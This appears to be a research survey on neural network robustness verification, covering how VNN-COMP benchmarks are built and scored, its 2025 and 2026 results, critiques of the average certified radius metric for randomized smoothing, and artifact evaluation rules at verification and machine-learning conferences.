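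Small differences in set-up can matter when instances are easy. In the 2026 competition, starting a tool took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds. The organisers measured this overhead and adjusted the time limits for it, but a paper that doesn't account for it could make a fast algorithm look slow.

Certified accuracy also depends on computation, though papers rarely combine the two in one number. Verification of Kaulen's six networks timed out 2,994 times. At 1,000 seconds each, these timeouts alone took the equivalent of 35 days of continuous verification without adding to certified accuracy. A limit of 100 seconds per image would give lower figures for the same networks. Training takes time too, which a comparison of verifiers never has to count.

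### Which instances go into the benchmark

In the example, the solved rate was 73% with 150 images and 95% with 800. Real benchmarks also differ in how many images they count.

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) includes an unscored benchmark, meant to measure the progress of the whole field, that uses the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images and drops only those that the network misclassifies. The number of images proved robust is therefore the certified accuracy on those 100 images, as a percentage, and readers from either community can use it.

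A year later, the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark used a much stricter rule. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the benchmark's designers kept an image only if the network classified it correctly, an attack with 20 random restarts found no adversarial example, and plain CROWN could not prove it robust. These conditions left 150 images in the invented test set.

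The version in the 2025 competition still leaves out images whose robustness plain CROWN can prove, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, but about 18% of its instances have known adversarial examples. The designers kept these to expose verifiers that wrongly answer "holds". A benchmark of small vision transformers still excludes nearly all images with known adversarial examples. A program that always answered "holds" would therefore do very well on it, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

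It makes sense to drop the easy images, because an image that every tool can prove robust in a second only uses up competition time. But this filter changes what a low score means. In 2026, Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then tries CROWN and a slightly stronger relative. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it found 33 counterexamples and proved none of the 200 instances. The designers had already removed every image on which plain CROWN succeeds, so this result doesn't show that CROWN is useless on these networks. The filter also hides any weakness that another tool may have on the removed images.

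The benchmark built from Kaulen's six networks goes further and selects images by how long α,β-CROWN took on them. For each network, it contains two images that took under 10 seconds, two that took between 10 and 100, three that took between 100 and 1,000, and three that timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the benchmark in the competition, but it had settled 95% of the images in the complete test sets with a longer time limit. The certified accuracies of the same six networks range from 28% to 66%.

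### A fixed network or a retrained one

Verification papers compare verifiers on a fixed network, while papers on certified training usually change the network and may change the verifier too. The same work can therefore score well by one side's method and badly by the other's.

Suppose someone retrains the network from the invented example to make it easier to verify. It now classifies 700 of the 1,000 images correctly. Attacks break 100 of these and fast bounds prove 560 robust, leaving 40 undecided. The verifier proves 10 of those robust, shows that 10 are not, and times out on 20.

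| | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Certified accuracy | 54% | 57% |
| Possible robust accuracy | 54–58% | 57–59% |
| Solved, among images left after attacks and cheap bounds | 73% | 50% |

Certified accuracy rose and the solved rate fell, even though the verifier is the same. The solved rate fell because the retrained network leaves the verifier only a few images, and those are hard. Neither figure measures ordinary accuracy, which dropped by ten points. That drop might matter most to someone who wants to use the network.

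### Norms, radii and chance

Most verifiers and certified training methods work with the maximum norm, while smoothing and most Lipschitz-bounded networks certify robustness in the Euclidean norm. A radius in one norm can be converted to the other, but the resulting guarantee is much weaker.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if each value changes by at most some amount, the Euclidean distance can be up to √3,072, or about 55, times that amount. A Euclidean certificate therefore needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover every change of up to 8/255 per value. Conversely, a maximum-norm certificate at 8/255 is guaranteed to cover a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03. Any method will look weak after such a conversion, because its designers trained and certified the network for a different set of changes.

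Smoothing certificates also hold only with high probability. At the usual error rate this barely affects certified accuracy, but it means the certificate for any single image has a small chance of being wrong. The ordinary accuracy reported beside the certified figure should be that of the smoothed classifier, with abstentions counted as errors.

Two smoothing papers can even give different radii for the same network. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, many papers calculate the radius from only the winning class's vote, which gives no radius if that vote is below one half. If the winner gets 45% of the noisy copies and the runner-up 20%, this formula certifies nothing, while the formula that also uses the runner-up's vote certifies a radius of 0.36σ. The simpler formula remains popular partly because it requires a reliable limit on only one vote instead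 of two.

### Average certified radius

Because smoothing produces a radius for every image, researchers often average the radii:

average certified radius = (1/n) × (sum of the certified radii of the correctly classified images),

where n is the number of test images, and a misclassified image contributes 0. The measure has an obvious attraction, since nobody has to choose a radius at which to compare methods. It also equals the area under the curve that plots certified accuracy against radius. If one classifier has a higher certified accuracy than another at every radius, it must have the higher average as well.

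Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using the metric. They examined 13 smoothing papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these tuned or designed their own base network and claimed the best results so far. Eight of the ten reported the average certified radius, and seven of the eight claimed the best results without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

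Sun and colleagues' theoretical objection starts with a classifier that ignores its input and calls every CIFAR-10 image a cat. All the noisy copies of an image get the same answer, so with 100,000 copies each cat gets the maximum radius of about 3.8σ, where σ is the noise level. Cats make up a tenth of the test images, so the average radius is 0.38σ. Noise cannot change this classifier's answer, so we can choose any σ. At σ = 2.5 the average is 0.95, higher than the 0.844 of the best trained CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper's comparison. They also prove that even at a fixed noise level, a classifier like this can reach any average with enough copies.

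The number of noisy copies can also change which classifier scores higher. One comparison uses a problem with two equally common classes and σ = 1. The first classifier always gives the same answer, while the second gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
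| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the classifier that ignores its input always scores higher than the one that gets every image right, though most people would prefer the second. With 100,000 copies, the first averages about 1.9, while the second stays below 1.3.

The cause is that the radius rises very steeply as the vote approaches 100%. Raising the vote on an easy image from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the average as raising it on a difficult one from 0 to 76%, and raising it from 10% to 49% adds nothing.

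To test whether this bias explains published progress, Sun and colleagues trained networks to exploit it. They began with ordinary training on noisy images and made three changes:

- After a warm-up period, they discarded every training image whose vote was below a threshold.
- They sampled the remaining images more often the larger their certified radius.
- They replaced random noise with noise of the same length that made the network fail, which gives the network something to learn from images it already handles well.

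On CIFAR-10, this produced the highest average certified radius at all three noise levels tested. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' gain over plain noise training. The table shows how certified accuracy changed on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| | Plain noise training | Training that favours easy images |
|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 0.562 | 0.760 |
| Accuracy without any perturbation | 68.7% | 59.3% |
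| Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 1.75 | 4.8% | 23.0% |

The average rose by a third, but the classifier misclassified almost a tenth of the images it would otherwise have got right. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with a high average that never learns certain difficult faces.

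Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 rose from 4.8% to 23.0%, which is a real improvement for anyone who needs protection at that distance, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. Favouring easy images also doesn't always do harm. At σ = 0.25, discarding the difficult training images and changing nothing else lowered accuracy without perturbation only from 81.3% to 81.2%, and it raised certified accuracy at every nonzero radius reported.

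The average is therefore a reasonable summary when the noise level and the number of copies are the same and one classifier's curve lies above the other's throughout, though the curves alone then show which classifier is better. When the curves cross, the average implies a particular trade-off between accuracy at small radii and accuracy at large ones, and few users would choose that trade-off if it were stated explicitly.

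Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius, which is similar to how papers on certified training report their results. For comparing results that use different numbers of copies, they recommend publishing the distribution of votes over the test images, estimated from about 100,000 copies of each image. If one network has a larger share of images above every vote threshold between 50% and 100%, it is better for any number of copies.

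### What a paper would have to report

Readers from both communities could work out their preferred numbers from four counts for each network and radius: images misclassified, refuted, proved and undecided. The counts should come from the whole test set or a random sample of it. If 1,000 seconds per image is too much for 10,000 images, a random 1,000 gives a margin of error of about 3 points. A few other details are needed to interpret the counts:

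- how many images attacks and cheap bounds had settled before the main verifier started, so that readers can reconstruct a filtered benchmark
- whether the network was fixed in advance or trained for this method
- the norm and the radius, measured on the original pixels
- the time limit, the hardware, and how any average running time treats timeouts
- for smoothing, the noise level, the number of copies, the error rate and the radius formula
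- whether the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic

A file with the result and running time for every instance would supply most of this information. It would also show whether two tools solved the same instances, which a cactus plot cannot.

Little of this requires new experiments. Ladner and colleagues already give ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy and timeouts for each of Kaulen's six networks, and the four counts follow by subtraction. For CNN-7 at radius 2/255, 1,646 inputs are misclassified, 1,092 refuted, 6,604 proved and 658 undecided.

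## What happens when methods from both sides run on the same problems?

Many of the difficulties with headline numbers disappear when all methods are tested with the same networks, inputs, time limits and hardware. Researchers have made such comparisons in individual studies and, since 2020, in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verifiers.

### Comparisons in research papers

*SoK*, by Linyi Li, Tao Xie and Bo Li (preprint 2020, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2023), compared more than 20 methods from both communities on one platform. Complete verifiers did best on small networks but were too slow for larger ones, where linear relaxation usually certified the most. This ranking is now mainly of historical interest because the leading verifiers have changed so much since.

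Matthias König and colleagues compared verifiers on 79 networks in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They ran the tools as an ordinary user would, without asking the developers to adapt them to each problem. No tool was best on every problem, and some settled queries that others missed, so running several tools can settle more queries than running only the best one. The study covered only local robustness.

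Certified training needs a different kind of comparison, because a new method's two-point gain over an old one may come from longer training or a stronger verifier. For CTBench, Yuhao Mao and colleagues at ETH Zurich retrained the main methods with the same training schedule, the same verification and carefully tuned settings. Almost all of them scored higher than in their original papers. The advantage of newer methods over older ones shrank considerably, so part of the reported progress had come from better tuning and verification.

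Brau and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Prach and colleagues compared the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of layer designs for Lipschitz-bounded networks. Designs with residual connections tended to do better. Brau and colleagues do not name a best design, because the choice depends on the available memory and computation, the architecture and the radius.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

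The table shows some of the highest recent results in the maximum norm. The 2/255 result comes from Ladner and colleagues, and Melis and colleagues report the other two.

| Method | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP (certified training) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| AD-CERT (certified training) | 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet (Lipschitz-bounded) | 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |

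At a perturbation radius of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is almost five points higher than AD-CERT's, with similar ordinary accuracy. A better verifier could add only about one point to AD-CERT's figure, so it would not close the gap. However, the numbers come from separate papers, and the networks were not trained under matched conditions.

All three certified accuracies are low compared with the accuracy that tests under attack suggest is possible. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 74% accuracy under attack, though this figure is not certified. Its developers trained it on 300 million generated images. The usual radius for measuring accuracy under attack is 8/255.

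Smoothing results use the Euclidean norm, so they don't belong in the same ranking. Sun and colleagues' classifier, trained to favour easy images, had 49.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already reported about 65% at that radius in 2022, using a pretrained image denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier.

The same applies to most Lipschitz-bounded networks. Murray's 36.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 is probably well below the best for this family, because it came from a small fully connected network.

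### How VNN-COMP scores a verifier

In VNN-COMP, some teams submit verifiers and others propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. The organisers run every verifier on rented Amazon servers. Each team chooses one of three equally priced machines. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, and the other two have a graphics processor but fewer virtual processors.

The teams that enter verifiers vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. In 2025 there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. For each instance, a verifier receives:

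- 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated"
- 0 points for a timeout, a crash or "unknown"
- −150 points for a wrong answer

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 94% of the time. In 2026, a tool called SobolBox answered 19 of the 21 instances in a benchmark of image generators correctly and 2 incorrectly. Its total was 190 − 300 = −110 points, which gave it a score of zero.

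There is no longer a bonus for speed. An answer one second before the time limit earns as much as an immediate one.

The organisers score a tool on each benchmark by dividing its points by the best tool's points and multiplying by 100. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so each benchmark counts equally whatever its size. In 2026, one correct answer on a benchmark of 12 control problems added 8.3 points to the final score, while one on a benchmark of 1,080 text-classification problems added about 0.1.

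Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that returned "violated" must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, every "holds" result for that instance is wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a "holds" result earns 10 points even if it is false.

### The 2025 results

Eight teams submitted verifiers in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1566.9 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1430.2. It also settled the most instances, 2,575 against NeuralSAT's 2,437.

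The tool that won a competition held alongside CAV comes largely from machine-learning research. Its developers list seven papers as its core, six of which appeared at NeurIPS or ICLR. The next three tools, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, have roots in formal methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, the leading tools in 2026 still use branch and bound with linear bounds on graphics processors, a pattern that Kaulen and colleagues noticed in 2025.

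The scores measure a whole submission, including its engineering and settings, so we can't tell from them how much of the lead comes from a better algorithm. Teams may adapt their settings to each benchmark before the organisers publish the final test instances. NeuralSAT's developers don't do this tuning, which may explain part of the 137-point gap. König and colleagues' study is a useful complement because most users can't have the developers tune a tool for them.

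### When a counterexample works on only one machine

In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the two machines rounded differently.

This matters when the margin is close to zero. At a radius slightly above 0.5, the example network from the earlier sections has a counterexample at a corner of the square, where the margin is barely negative. A verifier on a graphics processor might compute the margin as −0.0000001, while the organisers' machine computes +0.0000001. The check would then reject a real counterexample.

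Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on the organisers' machine with no tolerance, while the second allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The "wrong answers" column also includes "violated" answers without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Score, exact check | Wrong answers | Score, with tolerance | Wrong answers |
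|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 0 | 1600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 5 | 1360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 0 | 1218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

The total number of wrong answers rises from 62 to 495. Each tool's number of accepted counterexamples stays the same, while its number of accepted "holds" answers falls by as many as its wrong answers rise, so all 433 extra errors are "holds" answers. Borderline counterexamples likely became strong enough to refute them.

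Some of these "holds" answers may have been right. At a radius of 0.4999998, the example network's lowest margin is 0.0000004, so the network is robust. But with a tolerance of one millionth, the corner still counts as a counterexample, and a verifier that correctly proved robustness and answered "holds" would lose 150 points.

α,β-CROWN gained 33.1 points from the tolerance without settling a single extra instance. Scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, and the tools that had beaten it on some benchmarks lost points. NNV and nnenum swapped places.

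SobolBox accounts for 382 of the extra errors. It samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if none of the outputs it finds breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". With the exact check, it still had 1,122 accepted "holds" answers, compared with 1,074 for PyRAT, a sound verifier. The competition counts a "holds" answer as correct until someone refutes it.

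For 2026, the organisers changed the rule to require that a counterexample lie exactly within the allowed inputs. They compute the network's output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes other tools' "holds" answers. If it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets 10 points, but the other tools are not penalised.

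The new tolerance is a hundred times larger than in 2025, but it can no longer make a correct proof count as wrong. It also lets two contradictory answers to a borderline instance both earn full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because a different version of the software could still reclassify a borderline counterexample.

### The 2026 results

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July, and Ladner and colleagues describe them in full. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had 6 with 245. The table shows nine of the 13 tools in the regular track.

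| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
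| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the regular instances. It also won the extended track, with the maximum of 600 points against 574 for Vibecheck. Scores from different years are not comparable, because the number of benchmarks changed and each score depends on the other entrants.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It draws on both communities, combining zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming with α-CROWN-style slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The result suggests that someone who knows the published methods can now combine them quickly. It doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same, because Bak's group had already built nnenum.

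The competition counts false proofs and invalid counterexamples together as errors. Agate's developer attributes its poor result largely to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid, which would explain many of the 955 errors. The single α,β-CROWN error could be of either kind.

NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, although the competition reports list the same version of its code for both years. If the later listing is not a leftover from the 2025 description, an unchanged tool can drop two places when the benchmarks, rules and competitors change.

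SuperSimple, Kaulen's deliberately basic tool, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A standard attack therefore finds most of the counterexamples in this competition, and the more elaborate verifiers lead mainly because they find more proofs.

### Where the tools differ

The 2026 benchmarks include problems from both communities. The table shows the share of instances that six of the tools settled on four of these benchmarks.

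| Tool | Aircraft networks (186 instances) | Small image networks (180) | CIFAR-100 networks (200) | Certifiably trained networks (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100% | 84% | 80% | 63% |
| Vibecheck | 100% | 84% | 79% | 55% |
| NeuralSAT | 98% | 84% | 69% | 33% |
| PyRAT | 100% | 83% | 60% | 27% |
| NNV | 95% | 58% | 53% | 5% |
| SuperSimple | 49% | 82% | 17% | 18% |

The leading tools perform almost equally well on the aircraft networks, for which Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, and on the small image networks. On the image networks, even SuperSimple comes within three percentage points of the winner. Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks like this one, which have become so easy that they no longer separate good verifiers.

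The differences are much larger on the CIFAR-100 networks and on Kaulen's certifiably trained networks, which are typical of machine-learning research. Bounds that work well on the aircraft networks are not enough for these. On the certifiably trained networks, α,β-CROWN proved 27 instances, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16, PyRAT 6 and SuperSimple none.

The choice of problems could influence this result. Of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, the α,β-CROWN team proposed CIFAR-100 and helped propose six others. Kaulen selected certifiably trained instances by α,β-CROWN's running time, but this doesn't clearly favour α,β-CROWN, which had timed out on 18 of the 60.

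Several organisers also compete. Of the two general chairs, Taylor Johnson works on NNV and Stanley Bak works on nnenum and Vibecheck. Tobias Ladner, who helps run the evaluation, works on CORA. The votes on benchmarks, the public result files and the published scoring scripts make it hard to favour a tool without anyone noticing. Anyone can also check how the ranking would change without a particular benchmark.

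### Who does not compete

Randomized smoothing does not fit naturally into this format, because each instance concerns a fixed network rather than a vote over noisy inputs, and the answer "holds" does not allow for an error rate. A team could write the vote as one large network containing thousands of copies of the original, each with its own fixed noise, but a verifier would then have to analyse all the copies at once.

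The competition does include probabilistic methods, however. NNV and its Python successor n2v can use conformal prediction, which samples inputs to estimate a region that contains the network's output with a chosen probability. A smoothing certificate covers every input in the ball, whereas a conformal guarantee applies to randomly drawn inputs and can miss a rare adversarial example. The scoring rules treat a "holds" result from such a method like any other.

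Lipschitz certificates could enter, since they apply to a fixed network. On most benchmarks they would return "unknown" for nearly every instance, because those networks weren't trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. The benchmarks also mostly use boxes, with a separate range for each input, rather than Euclidean balls. The 2026 version of the property format allows non-linear constraints, so it might be able to express a ball.

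Certified training produces networks, but VNN-COMP fixes the network in advance. In 2025 the organisers wrote on the competition's website that they might divide the competition into categories such as "training/synthesis vs. verification", but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 rules have a training category.

The training methods are still included indirectly, because researchers submit networks trained with them as benchmarks. Besides Kaulen's six networks, the 2026 benchmarks include small image classifiers that the CORA team trained with intervals and zonotopes, a vision transformer trained partly with interval bounds, and a drone controller trained with branch and bound. The organisers have also invited more people to propose problems. In January 2026 they ran a half-day lab on how to submit benchmarks and tools at AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference.

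### Proofs as a future requirement

The 2025 and 2026 reports state the same longer-term goal of requiring a proof with every "holds" answer. Tools that answer "holds" from samples would then get no credit for that answer, and the organisers would no longer depend on another tool to find a counterexample.

Both of the top tools from 2025 could produce such proofs in Duong and colleagues' APTP format. The organisers would need a separate time budget for checking them, because Duong and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per claim, while many competition instances have a limit of around 100 seconds. Marabou, which writes its own proofs, did not compete in 2025 or 2026, although its team contributed a benchmark.

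Until then, the organisers plan to check results on benchmarks built with known answers, such as Manino's networks made from 3-SAT problems. This will not help with the hardest practical instances, where nobody knows the answer. On the certifiably trained networks, α,β-CROWN returned at least five "holds" answers that Vibecheck, the next-best tool, could not confirm. Only a proof would let the organisers check such answers without trusting α,β-CROWN.

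## What do conferences in each community require and reward?

VNN-COMP's organisers install and run every verifier themselves. Conference reviewers usually judge a paper by reading it, so conferences need other ways to check that its software works. At CAV and TACAS, a separate committee runs the software in a process called artifact evaluation. NeurIPS has authors fill in a checklist and encourages them to submit code. ICML and ICLR write their own rules, so the NeurIPS rules may not apply there.

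### Papers about software

CAV and TACAS both accept tool papers, whose main subject is a program. Under CAV's 2027 *Call for Papers*, a tool paper can present a new tool or a new version of an existing one, and it doesn't have to contain new research. It should cite refereed work that supports the tool's correctness and usefulness, and the organisers encourage authors to report how people have used the tool since it first appeared.

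Regular papers at CAV must contain original research. Reviewers judge them on correctness, technical depth, significance, novelty, clarity and transparency. Transparency replaced "elegance", which was on the previous year's list in SIGPLAN's *Call for Papers, 38th International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV 2026)* (2025). CAV also raised the page limit for tool papers from 10 pages to 18, the same as for regular papers.

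TACAS has two kinds of tool paper. According to ETAPS's *TACAS 2027*, a regular tool paper must explain what is new in the tool's techniques and compare the tool with its competitors and its own earlier versions. A tool demonstration paper, limited to six pages, only has to show what the tool does and why it is interesting, without new features or a thorough evaluation. ETAPS, the group of conferences that includes TACAS, also gives an award for research tools that have stayed reliable and well maintained.

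A team that builds a verifier can therefore publish its algorithm as a research paper, the program as a tool paper, and a major new version as another tool paper. The main track at NeurIPS has no category for tool papers. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors label a submission as general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results, and expects most papers to fall under "general".

### What the committee runs

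An artifact is the software, data or machine-checkable proofs that support a paper's claims. For a verifier, it would usually contain the program, the networks and properties used in the experiments, and scripts to run them. Beyer and Winter (2025) trace artifact evaluation to FSE 2011 and OOPSLA 2013, conferences on software engineering and programming. Twenty conferences in these fields, including CAV and TACAS, had adopted it by 2023.

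The schedule in CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* for 2026 shows how the process works:

1. After the acceptance notice, authors have ten days to submit the artifact, normally as a virtual machine or a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.
2. At least two committee members install the artifact and run a short "smoke test". They look only for technical problems, such as a script that crashes.
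3. Authors have five days to fix these problems.
4. The committee members read the paper, run the experiments and compare the results with the paper's claims. This takes about two weeks.

Any computer science graduate should be able to follow the instructions. If the full experiments take days or weeks, CAV asks for a representative subset that runs in about eight hours on a laptop, and ETAPS's *TACAS 2026* recommends the same.

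In eight hours, a reviewer's laptop could get through only 28 of the 2,994 queries that timed out in Kaulen's tests of certifiably trained networks, at 1,000 seconds per query. The committee could confirm that the verifier works on a sample, but not the certified accuracy reported in the paper. For 2025, CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* also asked authors to include log files of the reported results where possible, so that reviewers could compare their sample with them.

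Hardware and licences cause more trouble. CAV classes both graphics processors and quantum computers as non-standard hardware. It suggests replacing paid software with a free equivalent, or leaving out parts that authors cannot share. If the results then no longer match the trends in the paper, the artifact cannot earn the badge for working software. TACAS can exempt authors from some requirements because of special hardware, extreme computing needs or licences.

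Leading neural network verifiers often have these problems. Kaulen and colleagues list the hardware and licences of the seven tools in the 2025 competition. Four ran on a machine with a graphics processor. The five highest-ranked tools all involved a restrictive licence. α,β-CROWN (for some benchmarks) and NeuralSAT use the commercial optimiser Gurobi, CORA and NNV use MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed source. The two lowest-ranked tools needed no licence.

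### What the badges mean

A paper that passes can carry badges on its first page. CAV and TACAS both take their badge definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. The table gives the versions of these definitions that ETAPS uses.

| Badge | What it means |
|---|---|
| Available | The artifact is in a permanent public archive. It does not have to work. |
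| Functional | The artifact runs, is documented and complete, and fits the paper. |
| Reusable | The artifact is Functional and good enough for others to build on. |
| Reproduced | An independent team obtained the main results with the authors' artifact. |
| Replicated | An independent team obtained the main results without the authors' artifact. |

An artifact can receive the Available badge even if it partly contradicts the paper. However, a public GitHub page is not enough to earn the badge, because the company that hosts it could close the service. TACAS gives Google Code as an example.

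Artifact committees normally award only the first three badges. They can't award Replicated because they use the authors' own software, and ETAPS advises caution even with Reproduced, which requires a "subsequent study" that the committee may not have time to do.

None of the badges shows that a verifier is sound. If a bug makes a verifier return a false "holds", a reviewer's rerun will probably return it too, and the result will match the paper. A committee rerunning GloRo's published experiments, for example, would have had no reason to rescale the weights, which is how Tobler and colleagues exposed its worst bug. CAV's 2025 criteria included whether the artifact documented how the authors had tested the tool's correctness, for example by comparing its answers with those of other tools. The 2026 criteria do not list this separately.

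### When a failed evaluation can sink a paper

The consequences of failing artifact evaluation depend on the conference, the year and the kind of paper. Policies vary among formal-methods conferences smaller than CAV and TACAS. ATVA, where Ehlers published the triangle relaxation, rejects tool papers whose artifact fails. SPIN's *Artifact Evaluation* has a similar rule for full tool papers. FMCAD's *Call for Papers* makes artifacts optional for all papers, but a good artifact can improve a paper's chances.

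| Conference | Artifact for tool papers | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| CAV 2025 | compulsory | must earn at least Functional |
| CAV 2026 | optional | none |
| CAV 2027 | compulsory | must pass, unless the chairs grant an exemption |
| TACAS 2024 to 2027 | compulsory | reviewers take the outcome into account |
| ATVA 2025 | compulsory | must earn at least Functional |
| SPIN 2026 | compulsory for full tool papers | must earn at least Functional |
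| FMCAD 2026 | optional | can help |

At TACAS, tool paper artifacts are due two weeks after the paper, so reviewers receive the artifact evaluation committee's verdict before they decide on the paper. The 2027 rules require demonstration papers to "pass" the evaluation and regular tool papers to "undergo" it. A regular tool paper with a weak artifact might therefore be accepted if the reviewers like the paper enough.

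CAV dropped its artifact requirement for 2026 and brought it back for 2027. For 2026, authors only had to state in advance whether they planned to submit an artifact, and reviewers saw the answer. Anyone who planned to submit one but didn't had to explain why. The organisers gave no reason for either change in their calls. Workload may have contributed to the first change, since SIGPLAN reports that CAV introduced two-stage review the same year because submissions were rising. Each paper gets two reviews, and only papers with enough support get two more.

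CAV and TACAS apply their strict artifact evaluation rules only to tool papers. For research papers, artifact evaluation is voluntary, takes place after acceptance and cannot change the decision. A paper that introduces a new verification algorithm can therefore appear at CAV even if nobody outside the team has run the code.

### What NeurIPS requires

Every NeurIPS submission must include a completed checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and the effects of the research on society. Authors can also upload up to 100 megabytes of code, which is optional but encouraged because it helps reviewers assess the work. If the paper is accepted, the authors should provide public links to the code.

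Submitted code should include the training and evaluation programs, and ideally reviewers could run it without changes. If they can't, the authors must explain why. NeurIPS accepts special hardware and paid mathematical solvers as reasons, and both are common in this field. The solver exception applies only if the paid software does not contain the algorithm that the paper claims as its contribution. A team could submit a verifier that calls Gurobi, but it could not keep its own new bounding method in a closed library.

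NeurIPS's 2026 review criteria are quality, clarity, significance and originality. They do not mention submitted code or require anyone to run it. Under clarity, NeurIPS tells reviewers that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results. In its 2025 guidelines, NeurIPS told reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is "typically not grounds for rejection" and that authors should benefit from being open about their work's limitations. It repeats this advice for its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets.

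The checklist makes authors disclose what they have and haven't provided, while an artifact committee checks whether what they provided works. The checklist covers every paper and takes reviewers much less time. Artifact evaluation is a stronger check, but CAV and TACAS require it for only one kind of paper.

NeurIPS also has a programme for checking results after publication. Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018 as a small experiment inviting researchers to reproduce published results. After eight editions, it has become an official conference track, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026). The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept a study with at most minor revisions (NeurIPS, 2026).

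Such a study can go further than an artifact committee, because the researchers have months instead of weeks and can change the experiment. In certified robustness, for example, Voráček and Hein tried and failed to reproduce an attack on smoothing, and CTBench retrained older methods and got higher scores than those first reported. Rerunning the older methods' original code would probably have reproduced the lower scores. The programme's weakness is that a paper gets this scrutiny only if someone chooses to study it.

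### One verifier under both sets of rules

Suppose a team builds a verifier that proves more CIFAR-100 instances than α,β-CROWN. It needs a graphics processor and Gurobi.

A regular tool paper for TACAS must describe how the program works and compare it with other tools. The team must submit an artifact two weeks later. It would probably have to ask for an exemption because of the graphics processor, and it would need to arrange for reviewers to use Gurobi. For NeurIPS, the team has nine pages to present the method and its results. It also fills in the checklist, may upload the code, and explains that reviewers need a paid solver to run it.

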